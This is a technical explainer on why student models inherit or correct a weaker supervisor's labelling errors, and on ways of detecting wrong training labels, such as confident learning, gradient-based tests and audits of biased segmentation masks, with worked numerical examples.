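A student model corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it can't reproduce them without getting other examples wrong. Burns and colleagues found that students learned some kinds of error and not others, even when the labels were equally accurate. Several theorists have since explained why this happens in simple models. Some of their explanations rely on how examples resemble one another, and others on which patterns the student can represent.

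### Wrong labels with correctly labeled neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) treats the supervisor as a fixed function that gives the same example the same label every time. The supervisor's errors therefore aren't random, and theories of random or class-conditional noise don't describe them.

Their running example is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. The rule would wrongly label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive. A student trained on labels from such a supervisor can improve on them in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the supervisor on the examples the supervisor labeled. In coverage expansion, the student also does well on the examples the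 supervisor left unlabeled.

Whether either happens depends on the student. A student that only counts words can fit every label, and repeat every mistake, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". A student that uses a pretrained representation of sentences, in which paraphrases lie close together, may treat "an incredible waste of two hours" and "a horrible waste of two hours" alike, because they mean almost the same thing. The rule gives them opposite labels, so a student that treats them alike has to disagree with the rule about one of them. If most reviews like these are labeled correctly, the student fits the labels best by getting both right.

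The expansion condition makes this precise. Each example x has a neighbourhood N(x), such as the set of its paraphrases. Two sets of examples A and B satisfy (c, q)-expansion if, for every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B,

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

The left side is the share of A that neighbours something in U, and the right side contains the share of B that lies in U. For pseudolabel correction, A is the mislabeled examples of one class and B is the correctly labeled examples of the same class. The theorem needs the condition to hold only when U is the set of examples that some possible student gets right.

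Suppose the rule labels 100 negative reviews and gets 20 wrong. A student gets 72 of the other 80 (90%) right, and gives every neighbour of those 72 the same answer. If c is 0.8, those neighbours include more than 0.8 × 90% = 72% of the mislabeled reviews, which is at least 15 of the 20. The student gets those right too, so it makes at most 13 mistakes, compared with the rule's 20. An auditor who flagged every disagreement would catch at least 15 of the wrong labels, but would also flag the 8 correct labels that the student got wrong.

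Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on a class and d the share of those examples on which the student disagrees with the labels. If the student treats all neighbours alike, and some further conditions hold, then

student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

The bound is below α whenever d is less than 1.5cα. A similar guarantee holds under a stricter version of expansion for students that treat most neighbours alike, as real students might.

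They tested the two-word rule on IMDb film reviews, with a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained sentence model. Language models wrote the paraphrases. On negative reviews, the measured c was 0.85, and the student's error rate was 4%, compared with 11% for the rule. On positive reviews, c was 0.50, and the student's error rate was 35%, slightly worse than the rule's 33%. (The student's figures are the worst of five runs.) On reviews that the rule had not labeled, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%, much better than guessing.

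This is one small test, and the measured values of c come from a heuristic search because an exact check is intractable. The researchers also needed true labels to separate the correctly labeled reviews from the mislabeled ones, so someone who has only the suspect labels can't measure expansion this way.

Still, the condition helps explain why the faint fractures are so hard to find. The images most like a faint fracture are other faint fractures, which all have the wrong label, so c is close to zero. It is probably also close to zero when the labels are wrong on every long text, since a paraphrase of a long text is usually long too.

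### Errors the student can and cannot represent

Other results concern which functions the student can represent, rather than neighbourhoods. The mathematics is simplest when the labels are numbers, such as essay scores, and training minimises the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels. If f is the true score and e is the supervisor's error, the labels are f + e. A linear student can learn only weighted sums of a fixed set of features. With unlimited data, training finds the weighted sum closest to the labels, called the projection of the labels.

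The supervisor's error then splits into two parts, e = e_in + e_out. The student can represent e_in. The other part, e_out, is uncorrelated with everything the student can represent. If the student can represent the truth f, it learns f + e_in, and the squared errors are

supervisor: ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student: ‖e_in‖²

where ‖·‖² stands for the average square. The student inherits e_in in full and filters out e_out.

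Imagine two teachers who grade handwritten essays, and a student model that sees only typed transcripts. The first teacher adds two points for each standard deviation of handwriting neatness and one for each standard deviation of length. The second adds one for neatness and two for length. If neatness is unrelated to anything in the transcripts, the errors are as follows.

| | First teacher | Second teacher |
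|---|---|---|
| Squared error from handwriting | 4 | 1 |
| Squared error from length | 1 | 4 |
| Teacher's total | 5 | 5 |
| Student's error | 1 | 4 |

Both teachers are equally accurate, but the second one's student has four times the error of the first one's.

An audit that compares the student's scores with the labels can find only the errors in e_out, because the student's score minus the label is (f + e_in) − (f + e_in + e_out), or −e_out. The audit therefore exposes the handwriting bias but none of the length bias, however large the length bias is. Random errors are also part of e_out, because no feature predicts them, so the student filters them out. When Burns and colleagues built a student that could use every feature its supervisor used, the supervisor's systematic errors lay entirely within e_in.

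Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general version. They call the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's outputs the misfit, and show that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Here the student must be able to represent the truth, and its possible functions must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The student doesn't have to be linear.

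In the geometric proof, the labels, the truth and the trained student are three points, and the student is the representable point nearest the labels. Because the set of representable points is convex, it contains the whole straight line from the student to the truth. No step along that line can lead closer to the labels, since the student is already the nearest representable point, so the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The square of the side opposite that angle, which is the supervisor's error, is therefore at least the sum of the other two squares, which are the student's error and the misfit. If the student can only come close to the truth, or has limited data, the bound has extra error terms.

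In experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit. The researchers trained a 12-layer model of molecules to predict properties such as solubility, using labels from two-layer models, and saw much the same pattern when small language models scored school essays. They also used the supervisor's error minus the misfit to choose among supervisors, and this picked the best one on two of three molecular datasets. However, some of the estimates were negative, which a squared error can't be, so the extra terms were not negligible. (The method also needs the supervisor's true error, which someone without true labels doesn't have.)

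The result depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles and trained the worse model on the better one's labels, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. An auditor can measure disagreement without true labels but can't tell from its size alone which model is wrong. The larger network isn't always the better one. With too little pretraining data, an eight-layer network learned worse features than a two-layer one and became the weaker model.

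*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, replacing squared distance with the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The guaranteed gain is in cross-entropy, which can improve without changing the model's top answers.

### Why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value

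Li and Cai start from the same projection but drop the assumption that the student can represent the truth. A student that can't fully represent it has some error A even when it trains on perfect labels. After weak supervision, its error is A + ‖e_in‖², which improves on the supervisor's error by ‖e_out‖² − A. The student therefore does worse than its supervisor when A is larger than ‖e_out‖², the error it filters out. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. Those figures fit an A of 2 and inherited errors of 1 and 4.

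Developers who combine several supervisors usually give the most accurate ones the most weight. Li and Cai prove that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the error above A. Weighting by accuracy fails when one supervisor makes large errors that the student would filter out and only small ones that it would inherit. That supervisor gets almost no weight, though the student would learn more from it than from the others. In their simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured.

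Li and Cai show that a developer cannot always work out the right choice by training many students and comparing them, even with unlimited unlabeled data. They describe two worlds in which each example consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. In both worlds, supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. Their students can use u and z but not v, so they learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The true answer is u/2 + v in the first world and the opposite, −u/2 − v, in the second.

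Each squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients. In the first world, for instance, supervisor 1's error is 1.5u + z, so its squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

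In the first world, training a student on supervisor 1 increases the error, so a developer should use the supervisor's answers directly. In the second, training reduces the error by 3. But the examples, the supervisors' answers and the students' answers are identical in both worlds, so a developer can't tell which world they are in without information about the true answers.

Both supervisors in the example also add z, which is unrelated to the truth in either world. Because they share this error, comparing them would not reveal it, and every student inherits it. Even the best mixture leaves a squared error of 2, half of which comes from z.

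These results cover squared loss and a single linear learner that trains the same way on every supervisor's labels. Training only the final layer of a network fits that description, but ordinary finetuning fits it only approximately. All the experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice.

### What regularisation and pretraining add

So far the student has had unlimited data and a fixed set of features. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study other ways a student can outperform its supervisor. The first uses ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty λ on large weights that limits how much the model fits noise. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, it fitted some of the noise in its own training labels, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of this noise. If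 the supervisor's penalty was already at or above the best value, no choice of penalty lets the student outperform it. In their model the best value is the noise variance times the ratio of features to training examples, so it is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and there are half as many features as examples. In that case, a student can improve on a supervisor with a λ of 0.1 by changing the penalty, but not on one with a λ of 0.5.

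This mechanism removes the effects of random error in the supervisor's training data, but it gives little reason to expect the student to correct a mistake that runs through all of that data. A second mechanism is more promising. If the student's penalty favours the patterns that matter for the task, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible λ. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could create this preference.

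Their third mechanism comes closer to how people use language models. They study small neural networks on tasks with an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A pretrained student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keeps the knowledge of the hard part that it gained in pretraining. By analogy, a model that had already learned from many other sources what bones look like might need a hospital's labels only to learn that the task is to report fractures.

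Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine how much pretraining a student needs. In their model the answer depends on one direction in a space with very many dimensions. For certain hard tasks, a student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining on unlabeled data helps if the dominant pattern in that data lies close to the right direction, because it places the student near enough for the labels to pull it closer. The student's expected squared distance from the truth after T steps is then at most

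r^T · D₀ + (1 − r^T) · D_∞, with D_∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

plus terms that vanish as the number of dimensions grows. Here r is slightly below 1, so the weight shifts over time from the starting value D₀ to the floor D_∞. The first part of the floor comes from noise in individual training steps, and it shrinks with the step size δ. (G bounds that noise, and μ measures how strongly the loss pulls toward the truth.) The second part depends on φ, a limit on how far the supervisor's errors distort the direction of training. Smaller steps don't reduce it and neither do more labels from the same supervisor, though halving φ cuts it to a quarter.

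This is an upper bound on the student's error, so a student might do better. But in simulations the error leveled off, and with very long training it slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's, as it had for the students Burns and colleagues trained too long.

Yao and colleagues then followed two open language models through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. On each version's activations, they trained a linear classifier to predict which of two chatbot replies was preferred, using labels from a model of about a billion parameters. Classifiers trained on the first 15 or so versions of Pythia were no more accurate than the model that supplied the labels. Those trained on later versions were more accurate, but their accuracy then stopped rising and fluctuated. Accuracy also correlated with how easily a linear probe could read the relevant concept from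 the activations (R² was about 0.90 for Pythia on data about harmlessness).

The early failures are good evidence that the student needs knowledge of its own. The plateau is weaker evidence that the supervisor's bias sets the limit, because a linear classifier would also level off if the model's representations stopped improving. Comparing supervisors with different biases on the same saved versions of the model would help separate these explanations.

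### Supervisors that learned a misleading cue

The image experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which students gained less from a biased supervisor as their own data became more balanced, come with a theory that helps to explain this odd result. Call images that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on land, the minority. Let a be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, b its share of the student's, and t its share of the test set. In the simplest case, where the student has none of the supervisor's features for telling the two groups apart, the misleading cue contributes

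supervisor: k(t − a)²

student: k(b − a)²

to their squared errors, where k grows with how sharply the groups differ. Such a student can only learn how the supervisor behaves on average over the student's own images, and that average is most reliable when the mix matches the one the supervisor trained on.

If a supervisor is trained on 5% minority images and the test set is half minority, the supervisor's term is 0.45²k, or about 0.2k. The student's term is zero if its images are also 5% minority, but about 0.2k if they are 50% minority, in which case it inherits the whole effect. A mismatch in the other direction can also hurt the student. If the supervisor's images are 40% minority and the student's are 10%, the student can end up worse than its supervisor no matter how many images it trains on, provided the groups differ sharply enough.

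The theory fits the overall trend in the experiments, even though the four datasets had different misleading cues. Besides the birds and their backgrounds, the datasets covered faces in which age correlated with gender, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and everyday objects against typical scenes.

Liu and colleagues also tested the separate parts of their remedy, which retrains the student on its most confident examples. With a biased supervisor and balanced student data on Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead lowered accuracy on the worst-affected group by 8.6 points, while switching back to the ordinary loss lowered it by 2.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from selecting the examples. This fits the theory, because leaving out minority images moves the student's mix back toward the supervisor's.

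The theory assumes that both models could represent the right answer, and that the supervisor falls short only because it had limited data with correct labels, so more data would eventually correct it. This doesn't describe readers who mark every faint fracture "no fracture", since more of their labels would only repeat the error. The theory does suggest that students gain more when they and their supervisors encode the groups differently, and the similarity of two models' mistakes also matters for audits.

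### From simple models to language models

Most of these theorems apply to a student that trains only a final layer on fixed features. Developers often finetune the whole network, which changes the features, so the functions it can learn no longer form a convex set. Charikar and colleagues tried three non-convex cases in small synthetic tests, and the gain still matched the misfit. But Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains from finetuning the whole model than from training only the final layer. The simplest theories don't explain this difference.

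A more basic problem with the projection account is that a large language model can probably represent almost any pattern in its labels if every weight can change. Taken literally, the theory then predicts that e_out contains only random error. The student models trained by Burns and colleagues did better than this predicts, partly because their training stopped early. For language models, it seems more useful to ask which errors the student learns readily from its labels, given its pretraining. No theorem here covers that question, though the results on pretraining also favor this approach.

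This reading supports Burns and colleagues' worry that human errors will be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. A model pretrained on human writing probably has features that predict when a rater will hold a popular misconception. It might learn the misconception quickly and agree with the labels that contain it, but still disagree with labels that are wrong for less predictable reasons.

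## Can a model find errors in the labels it was trained on?

A model can find many of the wrong labels in its own training data, as long as most similar examples are labelled correctly. This helps auditors, who often have no other source of labels for a dataset they suspect. The best-known method, confident learning, combines several earlier techniques. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced it in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as a free program called cleanlab. It works with any model that outputs probabilities and needs no labels known to be correct.

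### Confident learning step by step

Because a network can memorise wrong labels, confident learning uses only predictions on examples the model did not train on. The auditor splits the dataset into, say, five parts, called folds, trains a model on four of them and records its predictions on the fifth. Repeating this with each fold held out in turn, a procedure called cross-fitting, gives every example a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

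The auditor then sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class *j* is the average probability that the models gave to *j* on the examples labeled *j*:

t_j = (1/n_j) · Σ p(j; x), summed over the n_j examples x labeled j

If the models are overconfident about one class, its threshold rises to match. A rare class that gets low probabilities has a low threshold.

The auditor then builds a table with one row for each given label and one column for each suspected true label. An example labeled *i* goes in row *i*, column *j* if its probability for *j* is at least t_j. If it passes several thresholds, it goes in the column for the most probable of those classes, and if it passes none, it stays out of the table. Cells on the diagonal count labels that seem correct, and the other cells count labels that seem wrong. The auditor scales each row so that its total matches the number of examples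 with that given label, then uses the cells off the diagonal to estimate how many labels are wrong.

The last step is to rank the examples that may be mislabeled. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) rank them by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If the table implies 200 wrong labels, they flag the 200 examples with the lowest margins.

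### Ten tomatoes

Suppose a grower has thousands of photographs of tomatoes labeled "ripe" or "unripe". Some of the tomatoes are a variety that stays yellow when ripe. The table shows ten of the photographs under two sets of labels, with wrong labels in bold. In the first set, someone has mislabeled two tomatoes by accident. In the second, the labeler doesn't know about the yellow variety and marks every yellow tomato in the collection "unripe".

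| Tomato | True label | Label, scattered errors | Probability of "ripe" | Label, errors on yellow | Probability of "ripe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, red | ripe | ripe | 0.9 | ripe | 0.9 |
| B, red | ripe | ripe | 0.8 | ripe | 0.8 |
| C, red | ripe | **unripe** | 0.9 | ripe | 0.9 |
| D, yellow | ripe | ripe | 0.8 | **unripe** | 0.2 |
| E, yellow | ripe | ripe | 0.7 | **unripe** | 0.1 |
| F, green | unripe | unripe | 0.1 | unripe | 0.1 |
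| G, green | unripe | unripe | 0.2 | unripe | 0.2 |
| H, green | unripe | **ripe** | 0.2 | unripe | 0.2 |
| I, green | unripe | unripe | 0.2 | unripe | 0.2 |
| J, green | unripe | unripe | 0.1 | unripe | 0.1 |

With scattered errors, the threshold for "ripe" is 0.68, the average probability of "ripe" among the five tomatoes with that label. The threshold for "unripe" is 0.70. Tomato C is labeled "unripe" but has a probability of 0.9 for "ripe", and tomato H is labeled "ripe" but has a probability of 0.8 for "unripe". Both probabilities are above the thresholds, so C and H go into the table as confident disagreements. The other eight tomatoes are on the diagonal.

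| | Suspected ripe | Suspected unripe |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled ripe | 4 | 1 |
| Labeled unripe | 1 | 4 |

The estimate is two wrong labels in ten. C has the lowest margin (0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8), H is next at −0.6, and every other tomato has a positive margin. The method therefore flags only C and H, which are the two mislabeled tomatoes.

When the errors follow colour, the models are trained on many yellow tomatoes labeled "unripe", so they predict "unripe" for D and E. The thresholds are now about 0.87 for "ripe" and 0.84 for "unripe". Five tomatoes fall just short of the threshold for their own label and aren't counted in the table, but no tomato passes the threshold for the opposite label, so the estimate is zero errors. The ranking doesn't help either, because D ties with four correctly labeled tomatoes and E has one of the highest margins in the set.

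### Where the assumption breaks

Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that every ripe tomato has the same chance of being mislabeled. A mislabeled ripe tomato then looks like any other ripe tomato, so the model gives it a similar probability of being ripe and it passes the threshold. Northcutt and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for many datasets, since a leopard is more likely to be mislabeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". This example correctly describes which classes people confuse, but it leaves open whether they mislabel some leopards much more often than others.

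The method can fail well before every yellow tomato is mislabelled. Suppose that, of 100 tomatoes, 30 are red and ripe, 20 are yellow and ripe, and 50 are green and unripe. Suppose also that the held-out predictions are ideal, meaning they match how often each colour gets each label.

| Which labels are wrong | Wrong labels | Found by simple disagreement | Found in the table of confident disagreements |
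|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of all ripe tomatoes, at random | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 40% of yellow tomatoes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 60% of yellow tomatoes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All yellow tomatoes | 20 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the thresholds make the result worse. If 40% of yellow tomatoes have the label "unripe", each yellow tomato gets a probability of 0.6 for "ripe". The models' top answer is correct, so an auditor could find all eight errors just by comparing it with the labels. But the threshold for "ripe" is about 0.89, the average of 30 red tomatoes at 1.0 and 12 yellow ones at 0.6. The yellow tomatoes fall below it, so the table shows no errors.

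The ranking would still put those eight tomatoes at the top, with margins of −0.2. An auditor who checks the first 50 suspects regardless of the estimate would find them, but one who trusts the estimate would check none. Once more than half of the yellow tomatoes are mislabeled, the ranking fails too, because the correctly labeled yellow tomatoes then have the lowest margins.

### Errors in well-known test sets

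Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to flag possible label errors in the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio benchmarks. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. Each worker chose the given label, the model's suggested label, both, or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it.

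On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels. The share varied widely:

| Test set | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
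| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Many of the false alarms were correct labels on unusual examples, such as a close-up of one part of an old sewing machine, or an airplane seen from inside the cockpit. Not all of the confirmed errors were clear mistakes. A majority of workers preferred the model's label in 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. A majority thought both labels fitted in 597 cases and that neither did in 293, and there was no majority in the other 598.

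"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw. The true rate could be higher because human reviewers checked only the labels that a model had flagged, so the estimate leaves out any errors the model had learned. This is strong evidence that well-known test sets contain many errors, but the estimate probably undercounts systematic errors the most.

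It also provides some evidence that models learn labeling errors as rules. On test examples whose wrong labels the workers had corrected, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary overfitting. The networks hadn't been trained on the test examples, so they could match the wrong labels only by generalising from their training labels, which presumably contained similar errors.

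Correcting the existing errors didn't change how the models ranked on the full benchmarks. But if the share of originally mislabeled images in the ImageNet test rose by just 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would do better on the corrected labels than the larger ResNet-50, while someone choosing between them by the original labels would still pick ResNet-50.

### Memorised labels and learned rules

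A model can agree with a wrong label for two reasons. It may have memorised the label of that example, even though similar examples are labelled correctly, or it may have learned a wrong rule from many examples with the same error.

Cross-fitting prevents a model from memorising the labels it is used to check. If tomato C is the only one of its kind labeled "unripe", a model trained without C learns nothing that would lead it to predict "unripe" for C. But removing one yellow tomato from the training data changes almost nothing, because the others have the same wrong label. With 20 mislabeled yellow tomatoes and five folds, each model still trains on about 16 of them. An auditor who already suspected the colour could put all 20 in the same fold. The models used to check them would then not learn the wrong rule, but they would also have trained on no yellow tomatoes, so their predictions might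 be unreliable.

Another way to avoid memorisation is to use predictions a network makes early in training. Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, so their early predictions often contradict wrong labels that they later reproduce. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared methods that use held-out predictions with methods that record a network's predictions on its own training data. Held-out predictions didn't consistently find more errors, and for most methods other than confident learning, predictions on the training data worked better.

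Their most reliable method averages each example's predicted probabilities over all of training, then measures how far the given label's average falls below the highest average among the other labels. The average includes predictions made before the network memorised its exceptions. No method was best in every setting.

Early predictions offer little protection against a wrong rule, especially a simple one, because a network that learns the rule in its first few passes through the data will already follow it in those predictions. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest texts, their student models learned this error much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

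### Reading memorised errors from gradients

An auditor may have only the finished model, with no record of its early predictions and no means to train more models. Li, Fan and colleagues propose a test for this situation in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (preliminary version, November 2026). They finetuned two image networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, on photographs that human annotators had labeled. In the noisiest set of CIFAR-10 labels, 40% were wrong, as were 40% of the labels for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

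The results for simple disagreement depended heavily on when it was measured. After two passes through the CIFAR-10 data, ViT-S disagreed with 39.5% of the labels in a sample where 39.4% were wrong. After 40 passes, it disagreed with 0.6%. By then the networks had fitted 99 to 100% of their wrong labels, so someone looking only at their predictions would have concluded that the data were nearly perfect.

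#### How the test works

The gradient of an example shows how each weight in the network would have to change to make the network fit that example's label better. Once the network has fitted a label, the gradient is very small, whether the label is right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore ignore its size and look at how it is spread over the weights. They take the absolute value of each entry and divide by the total:

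q(y) = |g(y)| / ‖g(y)‖₁

Here g(y) is the gradient of an example under label y, restricted to certain layers in the last four blocks of the network, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. They call q(y) the gradient allocation.

The allocation depends on both the image and the label. In each layer, the gradient combines the image's activations with an error signal propagated back from the label. A cat labeled "dog" has the activations of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so its allocation doesn't quite match the typical allocation of either class. If the auditor changes the label to "cat", both the activations and the error signal fit the cat class.

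To measure this, the auditor averages the allocations of all examples with the same given label, which gives a mean μ_c for each class c. The margin of an example under label y is

m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − max cos(q(y), μ_c), over the other classes c

where cos is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The auditor finds the other class that the example most resembles, recomputes the allocation with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new margin is higher than the old one.

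Suppose a cat labeled "dog" has a similarity of 0.70 to the dogs and 0.72 to the cats, a margin of −0.02. If it is relabeled "cat", its similarity is 0.90 to the cats and 0.68 to the dogs, a margin of 0.22. The auditor flags the image because relabeling it raises the margin. Relabeling a real dog as "cat" would lower the margin. The method needs no threshold or further training, and it checks 5,000 images in less than half a minute.

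#### What it found

The table gives the share of wrong labels that each method flagged after 40 passes.

| | CIFAR-10, ViT-S | CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-T | CIFAR-100, ViT-S | CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from label | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient test | 72% | 61% | 45% | 31% |
| Share of the gradient test's flags that were correct | 97% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

So a network can reproduce nearly all of its wrong labels and still contain usable evidence against many of them. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples from the CIFAR-10 training set with the noisiest labels and retrained ViT-S, its accuracy on correctly labeled test images rose from 72% to 89%. Removing the same number of examples at random raised it only to 73%.

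The researchers also ran confident learning on the same data, which required training four more networks. It separated wrong labels from right ones about as well as the gradient test did. Its estimates and precision imply that it flagged about 81% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100 for ViT-S, more than the gradient test, but with more false alarms. Held-out folds are therefore enough to solve the memorisation problem. The gradient test's advantage is that it needs only the finished model and its training data.

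The test did less well on text. Across nine combinations of language models and datasets, it gave a wrong label a higher suspicion score than a right one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After most of the models had fitted their wrong labels, the test usually estimated that 1 to 12% of labels were wrong, although close to 40% were.

#### Does it extend to systematic errors?

The experiments closest to this question use asymmetric noise, in which labels are changed to those of similar classes. In CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain classes, so that some trucks were labeled as automobiles and some birds as airplanes. In CIFAR-100, they changed 40% of the labels in every class to a related class. The gradient test found 86% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and 64% in CIFAR-100, and at least 95% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Confident learning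 found about 67% in both datasets, but only 56% of the labels it flagged in CIFAR-100 were wrong.

The results are impressive, but the errors are class-conditional rather than systematic, because the researchers chose the 40% at random within each class. The networks had to memorise which trucks were exceptions, and the test is designed to detect that memorisation. An experiment on systematic error would have relabelled all the red trucks and no other trucks.

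It is hard to predict how the test would do in that experiment. The red trucks would contribute to the average allocation of the automobiles, which would make each of them look more typical of its wrong class. But they might still produce activations like those of other trucks, in which case relabeling them might improve the fit. Pretraining would probably matter too, because both networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has its own labels for many kinds of animals and vehicles. Some of the evidence against the wrong labels may come from that training.

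People's labeling mistakes depend on the image, so the human labels give some indication of how well the gradient test finds systematic errors. It found a smaller share of these mistakes than of random errors. With ViT-S on CIFAR-10, it found about 94% of the wrong labels when the researchers had flipped a fifth of all labels at random, compared with 72% for the noisiest human labels.

The test also did worse on mistakes that many people would make. In another dataset, CIFAR-10H, about 51 people labeled each image, and the researchers trained on the answer of one person chosen at random. Images where fewer than 90% of people chose the true class had 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones. The test found 11 to 18% of the wrong labels on those images and 39% on the others. In CIFAR-100, it found 28% of the errors that confused related classes, such as two kinds of tree, and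 54% of the rest. These errors are a mixture of memorized exceptions and patterns, but the trend suggests the test finds a smaller share of errors as they become more systematic.

### When the labels for one group are distorted

In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested confident learning on label errors that depend on a known feature. In image segmentation, the label is a mask that marks which pixels belong to an object. Using 30,000 photographs of faces, the researchers shrank the masks of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the women and left the men's masks unchanged. This imitates annotators who draw masks too tightly for one group, as can happen in medical images with low contrast.

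The audit used five-fold cross-validation and treated each pixel as an example to classify. It counted the pixels where a model that had not been trained on the image confidently predicted a different label from the mask's, then divided by the area that either the mask or the model labeled as face. At first this worked well. For women, this percentage rose from 3.1% with no distortion to 9.3% when a quarter of their masks were too small, and to 15.0% when half were. For men, it stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. The audit also detected that the women's masks were too small rather than too large.

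Beyond 50%, however, the readings fell. The table gives the audit's reading for the whole dataset, and next to it the result of comparing the models' predictions with the women's original masks, which a real auditor wouldn't have. (The two columns come from separate analyses, so their trends are more informative than exact differences between them.)

| Women's masks distorted | Audit reading, whole dataset | Disagreement with the original masks, women |
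|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% |

When a quarter of the women's masks are too small, the models still mostly draw the correct outline, so they disagree with the distorted masks. When three quarters are too small, the models mostly draw the small outline, and much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the correct masks, as with the yellow tomatoes once most of their labels are wrong. When all are too small, the models learn to draw the small outline for women's faces and agree with the labels again. The measured disagreement is then almost as low as with no distortion, although the models' outlines are further from the truth than at any other level.

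Although the men's masks marked the edge of the face correctly, they didn't prevent the error, because the networks could tell men and women apart and so could learn a different rule for each. A simple classifier could identify a person's sex from the network's internal features with 93% accuracy when no masks were distorted, and with 98% accuracy when half or all of the women's masks were too small.

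Ordinary test scores were misleading in the same way. The usual measure is the area that the predicted and reference outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. As distortion rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men's and women's scores shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the distorted masks, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original masks. A developer who had only the distorted masks would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

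Even at 100%, the pixels where the models disagreed with the labels were still weak evidence that the women's masks were too small. Parikh and colleagues strengthened this signal with a model that learns a separate annotation style for each group and can then draw every face's mask in the men's style. The ordinary model found about 27 million pixels that seemed to be missing from the women's masks. The new model, trained on the same distorted labels, found about 93 million, and it reduced the true gap between the groups from 21.0 to 8.9 points.

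This shows that a model trained on a systematic error can sometimes help expose it, but only if someone knows, or guesses correctly, that the men's masks are the reliable ones. In another experiment, the researchers distorted 85% of the women's masks and 65% of the men's, by varying amounts. The audit's readings for the two groups were almost identical, even though the model's true accuracy was about 9 points lower for women. Drawing every face in the men's style closed only about 2 points of that gap, because most of the men's masks were wrong too.

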